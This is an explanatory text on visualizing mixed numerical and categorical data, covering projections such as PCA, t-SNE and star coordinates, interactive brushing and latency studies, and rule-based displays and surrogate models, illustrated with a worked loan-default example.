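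A plain cloud of symbols doesn't show why some of them are close together. Dennig and colleagues divide the plane into regions, each containing the points nearer to one symbol than to any other, and colour each region by its category on an attribute the reader chooses. On the *Titanic* map, colouring by sex splits the plane cleanly into left and right, while colouring by ticket class produces a patchwork. Sex therefore explains much of the layout, and class explains little. The software ranks attributes by how often neighbouring regions differ in colour, from least to most.

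The coloured regions can mislead readers about how many records each one represents, as Dennig and colleagues acknowledge, because a region's area is unrelated to that number. On a map of the loan table, the region for the four self-employed owners who defaulted could be as large as the region for the 74 salaried owners who repaid.

Dennig and colleagues compared their layouts with those of multiple correspondence analysis, the category-scoring method described above, on seven real datasets. One measure was trustworthiness, which is high when neighbours in the layout are also neighbours in the data. With the number of differing attributes as the distance, multidimensional scaling scored higher on five datasets (0.86 against 0.76 on the *Titanic*, for instance), tied on one and scored lower on one. It also had far lower stress on all seven, but that comparison is less fair because multidimensional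 scaling is designed to reproduce these distances and correspondence analysis is not.

They also watched five data scientists, either doctoral candidates or students with experience in visualization, use the map for 43 to 57 minutes each. All five found six clusters and two outliers on the *Titanic* map. On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, all five worked out the rule that an unpleasant smell indicates a poisonous mushroom, although two needed help finding the right pair of attributes. So experts can use the map after an introduction. Nobody did the same tasks with another display, so the study can't show that the map is better than other displays.

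### What distance means in PCA and t-SNE

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a much older method for numerical data. The software usually begins by expressing each attribute in standard deviations from its mean. It then finds the direction in which the records spread out most, and a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. These two directions, or components, become the axes of the plot. Each component is a weighted sum of the original attributes, and the weights, called loadings, show what the axis stands for.

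Suppose age and income have a correlation of 0.6 in the loan table. The first component is then

(age + income) / √2

with both attributes in standard deviations, and it captures 80% of the total spread. An applicant who is one standard deviation above average in age and one below average in income scores 0 on it. So does an applicant who is young and well paid to the same degree. If the lender plotted only this component, the two would coincide, although they are about 2.8 standard deviations apart in the full data.

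A PCA plot shows only two of many components, and leaving out the rest can shorten the distance between two records but never lengthen it. Points that are far apart in the plot therefore represent records that differ, but records whose points are close together may still differ in the components left out. The share of the variance that the two components capture gives a rough idea of how often this happens.

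PCA works only on numbers, so using it on mixed data brings back the problem of 0/1 columns. Dennig and colleagues describe a variant, factor analysis of mixed data, that rescales those columns as correspondence analysis does, to balance the influence of numerical and categorical attributes.

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, gives up on preserving all the distances and concentrates on neighbours. In outline, the algorithm works like this:

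1. For each record, turn its distances to the other records into probabilities, so that near records get high probabilities and distant ones get probabilities close to zero. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count.
2. Place the points on a plane and calculate similar probabilities from their positions.
3. Move the points in small steps until the second set of probabilities matches the first as well as possible, with a heavy penalty for pulling true neighbours apart.

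Points that lie close together in the plot are usually similar records. Long distances are much less informative. Two records may be five and 50 units from a third in the original data, but both have a neighbour probability of almost zero, so drawing the more distant one further away does little to improve the algorithm's fit. The algorithm also adjusts to how densely the records are packed, so the size of a cluster in the plot is a poor measure of how varied its members are. The axes have no loadings or inherent meaning, and some of the clusters may not be real.

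A reader can therefore be misled by small distances in a PCA plot and by large distances in a t-SNE plot. The reader can't tell from a scatterplot's appearance which distances to doubt.

### Star coordinates

Star coordinates are a projection that the user can adjust by hand. Each attribute has an axis that starts at the centre of the picture, like the spoke of a wheel. As RDocumentation's *StarCoordinates* sets out, a record's position is the sum of its scaled values times the axis vectors:

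position = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ

Here gⱼ is the record's value on attribute j, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and aⱼ is the vector from the centre to the end of that attribute's axis. A higher value moves the point further along the axis, and the point's final position combines the movements for all the attributes.

Suppose the lender has also recorded the size of each loan, and plots age, income and loan size on axes of equal length, 120 degrees apart. The axis vectors are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An applicant with scaled values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 has a horizontal position of 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.45 and a vertical position of 0.87 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.26.

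An applicant in the middle of every range, at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), is 45 years old, earns 60,000 and has a medium-sized loan. The three pulls cancel out, so the point lands at the centre. An applicant at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) is 65, earns 100,000 and has a large loan, but the three pulls cancel out again. The two applicants therefore appear as the same point, even though they differ on everything the lender recorded.

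The user can separate the two applicants by dragging an axis. If the lender doubles the length of the age axis, the first applicant moves to 0.5 on the horizontal and the second to 0.9. But applicants at (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8, 0.8), who were apart before, now both land at the centre. No arrangement of the axes can avoid such overlaps, because three attributes don't fit into two coordinates. With n attributes, there are always at least n − 2 independent ways for a record to change without its point moving. The advantage of star coordinates is that the user can try several arrangements of the axes and notice which points stay together.

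Dragging an axis works smoothly because the calculation is simple. *Axes Bundling and Brushing in Star Coordinates* (Rave, Molchanov and Linsen, 2021) describes the axes as the columns of a two-row matrix, which the software multiplies by each record. When the user moves an axis, one column changes, and the software can redraw even a fairly large dataset immediately. The axes usually start evenly spaced around a circle, but they can start where PCA would put them. Moving an axis to the centre removes its attribute from the plot.

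Rave and colleagues report that, in their experience, the method works well up to about ten axes. Beyond that, the axes cover one another and there are too many arrangements to try. They propose bundling strongly correlated attributes so that the user can move each group as one axis. Reading values off the plot is difficult with any number of axes. In the example, a point at the centre could have almost any income. Rubio-Sanchez and Sanchez (2014) count this difficulty among the method's main drawbacks in *Axis Calibration for Improving Data Attribute Estimation in Star Coordinates Plots*.

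In *Automatic MRI segmentation of para-pharyngeal fat pads using interactive visual feature space*, Shahid, Chitiboi and colleagues (2017) used axis dragging to help software find two pads of fat beside the throat in head scans. Each scan contained about twelve bright objects that might be fat pads, described by numbers such as their position and shape. No single number separated the pads from the other objects. The researchers dragged the axes, dropping those that affected both kinds of object in the same way, until all the fat pads in the training scans lay in a region of their own. They then saved the arrangement, and the software classified objects in new scans by how close they fell to each group.

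They used ten scans for training and 20 for testing, repeated this with different splits, and report no errors in picking out the pads. Testing on unseen scans makes this better evidence than a convincing picture. But there were only 30 scans, all from one German study, and if the same people adjusted the axes in every round, they had already seen many of the later test scans.

### Adding categories to star coordinates

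All the attributes in the fat-pad study were numerical. Matute and Linsen (2019), in *Hinted Star Coordinates for Mixed Data*, extended the method to mixed data, a few years before their experiment with parallel axes. Each category gets a block of its attribute's axis, and the length of the block is the category's share of the records. A record takes the position of the middle of its block:

g = F − P/2

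where P is the category's share and F is the total share of all the categories up to and including it.

For job in the loan table, self-employed applicants make up 30% and take the first block, so they are placed at its midpoint, 0.15. Salaried applicants take the remaining 70% and are placed at 0.65. Renters and owners are at 0.25 and 0.75. The gap is 0.5 for both attributes, as it is for any attribute with two categories, however the records divide between them. A difference in job therefore counts half as much as it would with a single 0/1 column, which reduces the excess weight of categories without a separate adjustment.

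The order of the blocks still matters if there are more than two. Suppose 70% of applicants were salaried, 25% self-employed and 5% retired. Salaried and retired applicants would be 0.625 apart in that order, but 0.375 apart if the designer swapped the last two blocks. The order is as arbitrary here as on a parallel axis. R-universe's *Interactive Gadgets for Radial Visualization Approaches* (2024), the manual for Matute's software package, also shows that the frequency blocks are optional. By default, the package gives the categories equally spaced numbers.

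The other addition is "hints", which are suggested changes to the axes that would raise a score for the quality of the projection. They help because most users won't find a good arrangement of many axes by trial and error. In Matute's package, the analyst can supply the score as a function of the points and their labels. The lender could use a score that rises as the repaid and defaulted loans move apart, and follow the hints until the two groups are as separate as the method can make them. But because this arrangement was chosen to show a separation, it will tend to exaggerate how well the attributes predict default for new applicants.

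### Age and sleep apnea

Shahid's 2016 thesis, *Upper Airway Segmentation and Interactive Visual Analysis to Investigate Obstructive Sleep Apnea*, applies a tool of this kind to mixed medical data on the condition, in which soft tissue in the throat repeatedly collapses and interrupts breathing. The tool projects people onto a plane and lets the analyst examine quantitative attributes, such as age and fat pad volume, together with categorical ones, such as gender. The analyst then looks for the attributes that best separate patients from healthy people. Shahid, Molchanov, Mir, Shaukat and Linsen published an article in 2020 on the joint analysis of numerical and categorical data.

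Age contributed most to separating the two groups. Other attributes that stood out were body mass index, gender, blood pressure, the narrowest side-to-side width of the throat and the volume of the fat pads.

Doctors already knew that age, gender and obesity are associated with sleep apnea, so the result is a reasonable check that the tool can recover known relationships from a real table of mixed numbers and categories. But because the case study involved only one dataset and no comparison, it can't show that a different analyst would have arrived at the same weights, or that the tool finds anything a standard statistical model would miss.

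In star coordinates, an attribute's weight is the length of its axis, and the data may not determine that length. For example, blood pressure tends to rise with age. In the extreme case where their scaled values were identical for everyone, one axis of length 1 for age would produce the same plot as two parallel axes of length 0.5, one for each attribute. An analyst who happened to drag the age axis first could conclude that only age mattered. Even a stable weight would show only how the groups differ, not that age causes the disease.

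Results can also change when the analyst divides people into subgroups. *Visual Stratification for Epidemiological Analysis* (Matute and Linsen, 2017) used star coordinates to plot sleep apnea data from the Study of Health in Pomerania, the same German study that supplied the fat-pad scans. When everyone was plotted together, moderate to severe cases gathered in the upper right, but mild and moderate cases overlapped. Plotting men and women separately on the same axes revealed that mild and severe cases were easier to tell apart among women than among men. Matute and Linsen had not yet tested the approach with epidemiologists, so this too is a demonstration by the tool's designers.

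### Do readers understand these plots?

Someone may read a scatterplot well and still not know what a distance in a PCA plot means. In *Model Literacy*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately. The "model" is the projection method, PCA or t-SNE, and "model literacy" is knowing how it works. They recruited 47 university students aged 18 to 25 and excluded three who had been unusually fast or slow, leaving 44.

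The students answered 35 multiple-choice questions, most of them about plots of a well-known dataset of wines. Five tested whether students could read a scatterplot. For each method, another five tested knowledge of how it works, and ten required students to use that knowledge to analyse a plot. In one t-SNE question, for example, they had to decide whether the distance between two marked wines in the full data was above average, about average, below average or impossible to determine. Each question had four options, so guessing would give an average score of 25%.

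| Questions | PCA | t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the method | 68% correct | 71% correct |
| Analysis of a plot | 58% correct | 57% correct |
| Average time per analysis question | 67 seconds | 36 seconds |

The students answered 97% of the basic scatterplot questions correctly, so their errors on the analysis questions can't come from trouble reading dots and axes. They came from computer science, business, biomedicine and similar fields, and some had been told in advance that PCA and t-SNE would come up. People without that background might well do worse.

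Students who knew more about a method also did better at analysing its plots, with a correlation of 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE. No student with a low knowledge score got a high analysis score for PCA, and only one did for t-SNE. However, three students knew t-SNE well and still analysed its plots badly. Knowing more did not make students faster either. With PCA, those who knew more tended to take longer, and those who took longer tended to get more right.

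These results are correlational. Xia and colleagues didn't teach the methods to only one group and compare it with another, so more able or more diligent students may have done better on both sets of questions. The advance notice doesn't seem to explain the link, because the correlations barely changed after adjustment for it (0.66 and 0.44). But the researchers didn't record how much anybody studied. The knowledge questions always came before the analysis questions and may have reminded students of what they needed.

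The knowledge tests also had low reliability, scoring 0.41 for PCA and 0.61 for t-SNE on a scale where 1 would mean that the five questions measured the same thing with perfect consistency. Unreliable tests usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, so the true link could be stronger. But in standard test theory, a test with a reliability of 0.41 shouldn't have a correlation much above √0.41, or about 0.64, with any other measure, and the observed correlation for PCA was 0.65. That correlation may be a little high by chance, or the five questions may be more reliable than the estimate suggests. Either way, there is little reason to trust the exact size of the correlation.

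Xia and colleagues expected the link to be stronger for PCA because they considered t-SNE more intuitive and so less dependent on knowledge. The difference between the two correlations was statistically significant. Their explanation is doubtful, however, because students did no better on the t-SNE questions than on the PCA ones. They answered the t-SNE questions in about half the time, but that could also mean the plots looked easier than they were. The two sets of questions also differed, so the contrast may be due as much to the questions as to the methods.

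All the wine attributes were numerical, so the students never had to think about how a distance combined numbers with categories. A reader of a projection of mixed data also needs to know how the distance combines them.

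## What does interaction add to a display?

A chart of home against outcome shows the lender that renters default more often than owners. It doesn't show whether the same holds for salaried applicants or for people over 50. Each of those questions needs another chart, which an interactive display lets the reader produce by clicking or dragging.

Heer and Shneiderman, in *Interactive Dynamics for Visual Analysis*, divide interaction into twelve operations in three groups. The first group sets what to show: visualize, filter, sort and derive (calculate a new column from existing ones). The second works on a display that is already there: select, navigate, coordinate and organize. The third keeps track of the analysis: record, annotate, share and guide. They illustrate the list with existing tools and invite others to correct it, so it describes what tools offer rather than which operations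 help most. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Operation | What a person can ask | On the loan table |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | What remains without these records? | Hide everyone who owns a home |
| Sort or reorder | What comes first, and what belongs side by side? | Rank the four groups by default rate, or move the job axis next to outcome |
| Select (brush) | Where are these records? | Highlight the renters |
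| Coordinate (linked views) | Where are the same records in the other displays? | See the renters' ages and incomes |
| Navigate (drill down) | What is inside this group? | Open the self-employed renters and read their 40 rows |
| Record | Which steps led to this view? | Go back to the view before the last filter |

The right control for a filter depends on the type of attribute. Checkboxes suit home and job, while a slider with two handles suits age and income. If the display updates immediately, the lender can try a range, see the result, and undo the change.

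Filtering is also a way to search for a good combination of categories. Tyagi, Cao and colleagues (2019) built *ICE* for researchers who had measured a computer system's speed in about 100,000 configurations, which varied in settings such as file system type and block size. A bar for each category shows the distribution of speeds. As the analyst switches categories off, the bars update and a separate panel records how the speed changed at each step.

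Tyagi and colleagues describe an analyst who picks the best file system, then the best block size, and so on until the speed stops improving. This can miss the best combination. Suppose file system A has a speed of 100 with any block size, while B has a speed of 60 with small blocks and 130 with large ones. A has the better average (100 against 95), so an analyst who goes by averages discards B and misses the speed of 130. The bars in ICE reduce this risk because they show each category's full range as well as its average.

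Reordering matters because parallel axes directly show relationships only between neighbouring axes. It also matters in tables, such as Heer and Shneiderman's grid of who knows whom in a social network. The grid looks like noise when the names are in alphabetical order. When the software puts connected people next to each other, the communities appear as blocks.

Drilling down usually starts from an overview, but it can also start from a search. A lawyer preparing for a trial would do better to search for the closest cases and then expand to the ones they cite than to start with an overview of every court decision in US history.

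### A brush is a conditional probability

Brushing means selecting part of a display so that the software highlights the matching records. In linked views, the software also highlights those records in every other display of the table. In one of Heer and Shneiderman's examples, an analyst brushes the highest-paid baseball players in one scatterplot. The other plots show that these players tend to be good hitters, but show little pattern in their career length or fielding.

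Matute and Linsen point out that any such selection on parallel axes is a question about conditional probability. For the loan table, the answer is a ratio of two counts:

P(default | selection) = selected applicants who defaulted / all selected applicants

With nothing selected, the default rate is 25%, since 50 of the 200 applicants defaulted. Brushing "rent" selects 100 applicants, of whom 40 defaulted, so the rate rises to 40%. Adding "self-employed" narrows the selection to 40 applicants, of whom 28 defaulted, and the rate rises to 70%. The rates for these selections describe applicants who rent, so the lender can't use them to predict what would happen if a renter bought a home.

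The display may not show the percentages directly. Suppose the outcome chart has a bar of 150 for repaid loans and a bar of 50 for defaults. Brushing "rent" highlights 40 of the 50 defaults, or 80% of that bar, but this is the share of defaulters who rent. To get the default rate among renters, the reader has to compare the highlighted parts of the two bars, 40 defaults and 60 repaid loans. When the lender adds "self-employed", the highlighted part of the defaults bar shrinks from 80% to 56%, even though the default rate has gone up. Filtering avoids this problem by removing everybody else, so the bars shrink to 28 defaults and 12 repaid loans, but the lender can no longer compare the group with the rest.

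Brushing a numerical variable works the same way. The lender could select ages 20 to 30 and slide that range along the axis while watching the outcome chart. For categories, Tuor and colleagues recommend checkboxes instead.

Software can store a brush as a list of records or as a condition. If the lender saves the condition "income between 20,000 and 40,000", the selection will include next month's applicants in that range, and the lender can apply the condition to a different chart. A saved list would contain only the old applicants.

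### Selecting attributes as well as records

A lender whose table has five columns can brush one and look at the other four. A hospital table may have hundreds, too many to check after every selection.

Turkay and colleagues developed dual analysis, which links a view of the records to a view of the attributes. In the attribute view, each attribute is a point positioned by summary statistics such as its standard deviation. When the analyst selects some records, the software recalculates the statistics for that group and shows how far each attribute has moved. For example, if the analyst selects people taller than 1.8 metres, weight may move a long way, which suggests that it is related to height. The analyst can also select attributes to examine more closely in the view of the records.

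The original method could place only quantitative attributes, since job has no standard deviation. Müller, Garrison and colleagues, in *Integrated Dual Analysis of Quantitative and Qualitative High-Dimensional Data*, extend it to mixed data by using measures that work for both types. One of these is the coefficient of unalikeability:

u = pairs of records that differ / all pairs of records

Two values count as different if their labels differ or, for numbers, if the gap between them exceeds a threshold. The default threshold is 5% of the attribute's range, which is 2.5 years for age in the loan table, and the user can adjust it. Without a threshold, almost every pair of incomes would count as different, so income would always look extremely varied.

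The loan table reveals a weakness in this measure:

| Selection | Default rate | Unalikeability of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25% | 0.38 |
| Renters | 40% | 0.48 |
| Self-employed renters | 70% | 0.43 |

Selecting the renters moves outcome by 0.11. Narrowing the selection to self-employed renters leaves outcome only 0.05 from where it started, although the default rate has almost tripled. The coefficient measures how mixed a group is, and a group with 70% defaults is about as mixed as one with 30%. The other measures of spread that Müller and colleagues use for categories have the same problem, because they depend on the sizes of the categories but not on which category is which. An analyst who relied on the view of attributes could miss the most important group in the table, though the view of the records would still show it.

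Müller and colleagues tried the method with a senior neurologist and a medical student on the records of 307 patients with disease of the brain's small blood vessels. They present it as a way to generate hypotheses, which then need testing by other means.

### What half a second of delay does

When a brush highlights the matching records immediately, a person can sweep it across an axis and watch the other charts change. In *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, Liu and Heer tested a half-second delay in this response.

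Sixteen people experienced in data analysis each explored two datasets for up to 30 minutes. One dataset held 4.5 million social network check-ins and the other held 140 million US flights. The tool ran at normal speed for one dataset, and for the other the researchers added 500 milliseconds to each operation, so brushing took 520 milliseconds instead of 20 and zooming took 1,500 instead of 1,000. They varied the order of the datasets and the speeds, didn't mention the delay, and asked people to say aloud whatever they found interesting. They had first tried adding one second, but pilot participants found the tool unusable.

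With the delay, people brushed less, saw less of the data, and made fewer observations, generalizations and hypotheses per minute, even though they spent about as long on each dataset. The loss was mainly in findings that drew on several charts at once, which depend on brushing. Findings from a single chart did not fall significantly. The delay had no significant effect on how often people tried to zoom, perhaps because zooming was already slow. Afterwards, six of the 16 participants had not noticed any difference in speed, and 15 thought the delay had not influenced them.

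People who began with the slow version also made fewer observations in their second session, at normal speed. Liu and Heer interpret this as a lasting effect of the delay. But this compares eight people who started with the delay with eight who ended with it, so the first eight may just have been less talkative. The main result doesn't have this problem, because it compares each person with themselves. For that result, though, Liu and Heer counted what people said without checking whether it was true.

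In *How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis* (2017), Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues tested longer delays on 24 students. Each student used three versions of a tool, for up to 12 minutes per version. One version answered almost immediately. Another showed nothing until the full result was ready, after 6 seconds for half the students and 12 for the rest. The third showed a rough result immediately and refined it over the same 6 or 12 seconds.

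| Version | Insights per minute | Brushes per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate result | 1.48 | 4.6 |
| Rough result, then refined | 1.36 | 2.1 |
| Nothing until the full result | 1.07 | 1.2 |

Students had significantly fewer insights when they had to wait for the full result than with either of the other versions, which did not differ significantly from each other. Rough results therefore look like a good substitute when a dataset is too big for instant answers. But Zgraggen and colleagues didn't score the insights for accuracy either, and this matters more here because students with the refining version let the result finish only 46% of the time. Some of their insights may have come from early estimates that later changed.

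Battle, Crouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Latency and Task Complexity in Predicting Visual Search Behavior*, found a more limited effect on a different task. They asked people online to find a picture of a dinosaur in a grid of 400 images, nearly all of birds, by dragging a small window across it. The grid contained two dinosaurs, and the images on the way to one of them loaded up to 14 seconds late. If delay affects where people search, people should tend to find the other dinosaur first.

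Delay made no significant difference when people had no hint or knew only which half of the grid to search. When they knew the dinosaur was either straight left or straight right, 19 of 20 people found the fast one first at the longest delay, compared with 10 of 21 with no delay. A repeat with delays spread evenly between 0 and 14 seconds showed only a weak trend, not significant at the 0.05 level. A half-second delay had no effect in pilot tests.

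This is compatible with the earlier result, because dragging a window across a grid is panning, and Liu and Heer found that delay had no significant effect on how often people tried to pan. A designer who can make only some operations fast should probably start with brushing.

### Do people make fewer errors with interactive displays?

These experiments compare fast interaction with slow interaction, so they can't show how either compares with a static display. Matute and Linsen offer some evidence on this by comparing their results with those of Tuor and colleagues, whose participants had almost no way to interact with the display.

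| Display | Error rate, almost no interaction | Error rate, interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel coordinates | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Parallel sets | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Matute and Linsen take the lower rates as a sign that interaction reduces errors, but almost everything else differed too. With the fixed displays, participants named the most common category in data with two attributes. With the interactive ones, they answered the three exact questions about conditional probability, in data with eight attributes. Two of those three questions had only three possible answers, which made a lucky guess more likely. The two studies also recruited and screened people differently. Some of these differences would raise the error rate and others would lower it, so we can learn little about the effect of interaction from the size of the drop. A proper test would give everyone the same display and questions,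 and switch on the interactive controls for a randomly chosen half.

Some questions are close to impossible to answer without interaction. On a fixed plot with eight axes, a reader who wants to know which disease is most common among people over 50 has to follow hundreds of overlapping lines. With a brush, the reader can pick out the lines for those people by dragging the mouse once along the age axis.

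### Time, effort and expectations

People have to learn the controls and then remember to use them. On four of the five displays in Matute and Linsen's experiment, 20% to 30% of participants never moved an axis during the nine tasks, although the tutorial had covered it. Parallel sets, which were slow to use, also had the most controls.

Linked views can also become confusing, because after several selections in different charts it may be hard to tell why a given record is highlighted. Heer and Shneiderman warn that even an experienced analyst can lose track after a coffee break. A recorded history helps, especially if it stores meaningful steps such as "filtered to renters" instead of mouse clicks. Some tools show this history as a comic strip of past views, so the analyst can return to an earlier step and try a different branch. An analyst can also save a sequence of steps and run it on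 another dataset.

A less obvious drawback is that an interactive display shows only what the user asks for. Suppose the lender already believes that renters are bad risks. The lender brushes "rent", sees the default rate rise from 25% to 40%, and stops there. But 60 of the 100 renters are salaried, and only 20% of those default, which is below the average for all applicants. Brushing salaried applicants as well would have shown this, but the lender had no reason to try it.

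Slow tools may make this worse. One student in the study by Zgraggen and colleagues said that waiting gave them time to think but might keep them from finding interesting facts, "because you're going in with an idea". That is one person's impression, and some evidence suggests that slowness can be useful. Liu and Heer cite an experiment in which people solved a sliding-tile puzzle in fewer moves when each move took more effort, because they planned ahead. But people exploring a table often don't have a known goal to plan for, as they do in a puzzle.

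Even with instant responses, there are too many selections to try by hand. If the lender divides age and income into five bands each, and can set each of age, income, home and job to one value or leave it open, there are 6 × 6 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 323 selections. Someone brushing will try a few, probably the ones they already suspect.

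## How do people find and check rules on screen?

A computer can check all 323 of those selections in a moment and list the ones with unusual default rates. Programs usually present each finding as a rule with conditions and an outcome, such as "rents and self-employed, so defaults". Three numbers measure how well a rule holds.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for this rule |
|---|---|---|
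| Support | Records that meet the conditions and have the outcome / all records | 28/200 = 14% |
| Confidence | Records that meet the conditions and have the outcome / records that meet the conditions | 28/40 = 70% |
| Lift | Confidence / share of all records that have the outcome | 70%/25% = 2.8 |

A rule's confidence is the conditional probability an analyst finds by brushing. Lift is that probability divided by the rate for all applicants. The rule for self-employed renters has a lift of 2.8, meaning they default 2.8 times as often as applicants in general. A lift of 1 would mean they default as often as everyone else.

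Each of these numbers can mislead on its own. The rule "rents, so repays" has a confidence of 60%, but its lift is only 0.8 because renters repay less often than applicants overall, 75% of whom repay. If the table had two applicants over 68 and both had defaulted, the rule "over 68, so defaults" would have a confidence of 100% and a lift of 4, but a support of only 1%. Lift also doesn't depend on a rule's direction. "Defaults, so rents and is self-employed" has the same lift as the reverse rule, 2.8, but a different confidence, 56%.

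### Searching for rules

An analyst normally sets a minimum support and a minimum confidence, and the program lists every rule that reaches both. It can skip most combinations because adding a condition never raises the support. If only three self-employed applicants under 25 defaulted, no subgroup of them can contain more than three defaults. A wide search will find some rules that hold only by chance.

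If the lender searches for rules about default that use home and job, with at least 10% support and at least 50% confidence, two rules pass.

| Conditions | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents and self-employed | 14% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Self-employed | 16% | 53% | 2.1 |

The second rule is a diluted version of the first rather than a separate finding. Self-employed owners default only 20% of the time, below the average for all applicants, but a lender who relied on the second rule would treat them as bad risks.

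Heike Hofmann, Arno Siebes and Adalbert Wilhelm proposed interactive mosaic plots in 2000 to show a rule next to its alternatives. In one version, each combination of conditions gets a bar of the same height, and the bar's width shows how many records it contains. When the user selects an outcome, the software fills each bar up to the confidence of the matching rule, so the filled area shows the rule's support.

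For the loan table, the bar for self-employed renters would be 40 applicants wide and 70% full. The bars for salaried renters and self-employed owners would both be 20% full, and the bar for salaried owners 7.5% full. The lender could see that self-employment goes with a high default rate only among renters. But every extra condition multiplies the number of bars, so five conditions with two categories each would need 32. The plot works well for checking one short rule but poorly for looking through hundreds.

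### Rules that describe a model

A rule can also describe a model instead of the applicants. Its outcome is then the model's prediction rather than what really happened. The four-row loan model predicts that all 40 self-employed renters will default, so the rule "rents and self-employed, so defaults" has a confidence of 100% as a description of the model. As a description of the applicants, its confidence is 70%. A lender who confuses the two could conclude that every self-employed renter defaults.

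Some models are made of rules, so software can read the rules straight out of them. Others, such as neural networks, contain nothing that looks like a rule. For these, an analyst can fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the predictions of a complex one. Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018), in *RuleMatrix*, build a surrogate out of rules in four steps:

1. Create sample inputs that resemble the training data.
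2. Run the original model on each sample and record its prediction.
3. Fit a list of rules to those predictions, ignoring the true outcomes.
4. Measure how often the rules and the model agree.

In the first step, the software handles mixed data by counting how often each combination of categories occurs, then estimating how the numbers are distributed within each combination. For the loan table, about 20% of the invented applicants would be self-employed renters, with ages and incomes close to those of real self-employed renters. Ming and colleagues use invented records because real tables are often small and the rules should also match the model on records outside the table.

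The fourth step gives the surrogate's fidelity, the share of cases in which it makes the same prediction as the model:

fidelity = cases in which the rules and the model agree / all cases

Suppose the lender now has a more complex model and describes it with one rule: applicants who rent and are self-employed will default, and all others will repay. The model itself predicts default for 38 of the 40 applicants the rule covers, and for 6 others.

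| | Model predicts default | Model predicts repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Rents and self-employed | 38 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 154 |

The rule agrees with the model on 38 + 154 = 192 of the 200 applicants, so its fidelity is 96%, but a surrogate that predicted repayment for everybody would already have a fidelity of 78%. The rule also misses 6 of the model's 44 default predictions, or 14%, and so doesn't explain why the model predicted default for those six applicants. Fidelity also differs from accuracy, because a surrogate with perfect fidelity would repeat all of the model's mistakes.

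Ming and colleagues tested their method on seven public datasets, with three neural networks of different depths and one other type of model. Average fidelity ranged from 86.8% to 97.9%. On a set of bank marketing records, it fell from 96.4% for a network with one hidden layer to 89.1% for one with four, which suggests that deeper networks can be harder to imitate. Adding invented records generally raised fidelity but also made the lists of rules much longer. Ming and colleagues therefore start with as many invented records as real ones and add more until the fidelity is good enough or the list gets too long, at around 60 rules.

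### Rows, columns and filters

Sixty rules written as text are hard to compare, because income may come first in one rule and third in the next. RuleMatrix puts the rules in a grid with one row for each rule and one column for each feature. If a rule has a condition on income, its cell in the income column shows a small chart of all incomes, with the range that meets the condition shaded. The reader can compare income conditions across rules by looking down that column.

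The rules form an ordered list, so each one applies only to records that no earlier rule has matched. If the lender's first rule is about self-employed renters and the second is about applicants under 25, the second applies only to applicants under 25 who aren't self-employed renters. This is easy to forget, so a diagram to the left of the grid shows the records as a stream flowing down the list, with a branch leaving at each rule.

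To the right of each rule, a small circle shows its fidelity and a bar shows how many of the model's predictions are wrong. The user can hide rules with low support or confidence, restrict the display to some of the records, or type in a new record to see the original model's prediction and the matching rule.

Ming and colleagues used these controls to look for mistakes in a neural network that predicted diabetes from the records of 768 women. The rules indicated that young patients and those with low or high blood sugar were mostly easy cases. After these were filtered out, 74 patients remained, and the network was right for 62% of them. After patients with a low body mass index or a very strong family history of diabetes were also removed, 62 remained, and the network was right for only 56% of them. Ming and colleagues then added 31 extra records from this group to the training data and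 retrained the network. Average accuracy over ten runs rose from 72.4% to 75.5%, or about six more correct predictions on a test set of 192 patients. They report no comparison with 31 extra records chosen at random, so part of the gain may not be due to the rules.

*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) presents SuRE, a tool in which the user sets a minimum fidelity for each rule, a maximum number of conditions and a minimum coverage before the software creates the rules. Coverage is the share of records that meet a rule's conditions, whatever the outcome, so the rule about self-employed renters has a coverage of 20%. The software also sorts each number into a bin, by default low, medium or high, because few readers know whether a skin thickness of 31 is high.

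SuRE then fits 100 decision trees to the model's predictions. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about a record, such as "does this applicant rent?", and every path through it is a rule. The software follows each path until it reaches a rule that meets the user's limits. From these rules, it first picks the one that covers the most records, then the one that covers the most remaining records, and so on. It stops when another rule would add less than 0.5% of the records that all the collected rules can cover.

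On ten public datasets, this usually took about 15 rules or fewer. When the model had two possible predictions, two conditions per rule were often enough to cover almost all records. A single surrogate tree needed longer rules to cover as many records, because all paths in a tree share their first few splits.

SuRE shows the rules as a tree in which conditions on the same feature appear in the same column. Each node's size shows how many records it covers, its colours show the records' true outcomes, and shading marks the original model's errors. The user can switch to a plain or indented list.

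### Models that already contain rules

A random forest is a model in which many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the records, vote on the prediction. Software can read its rules directly, without a surrogate, but the number of rules makes them hard to work with. *Random Forest interpretability* (Popolin Neto, 2022) describes a forest of 128 trees for diagnosing breast cancer that contained 3,278 rules.

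Popolin Neto's tool, Explainable Matrix, also uses a grid with rules as rows and features as columns, but each cell contains only a coloured bar marking the range of values. A row can be as thin as one line of pixels, so thousands of rules fit on a screen. Hiding rules with low coverage leaves the broad patterns visible. In the cancer example, low values of the main features mostly appeared in rules for benign samples and high values in rules for malignant ones.

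Two other views deal with one record at a time. The first shows the rules that applied to it, one from each tree, and how the trees' votes added up. The second shows the smallest changes to the record that would make individual trees switch their votes. In an invented scenario with real loan data, a bank manager uses these views to explain a rejection. The manager finds that the prediction becomes "approved" if the applicant borrows 867 instead of 1,207 and repays it in 15 instalments instead of 24.

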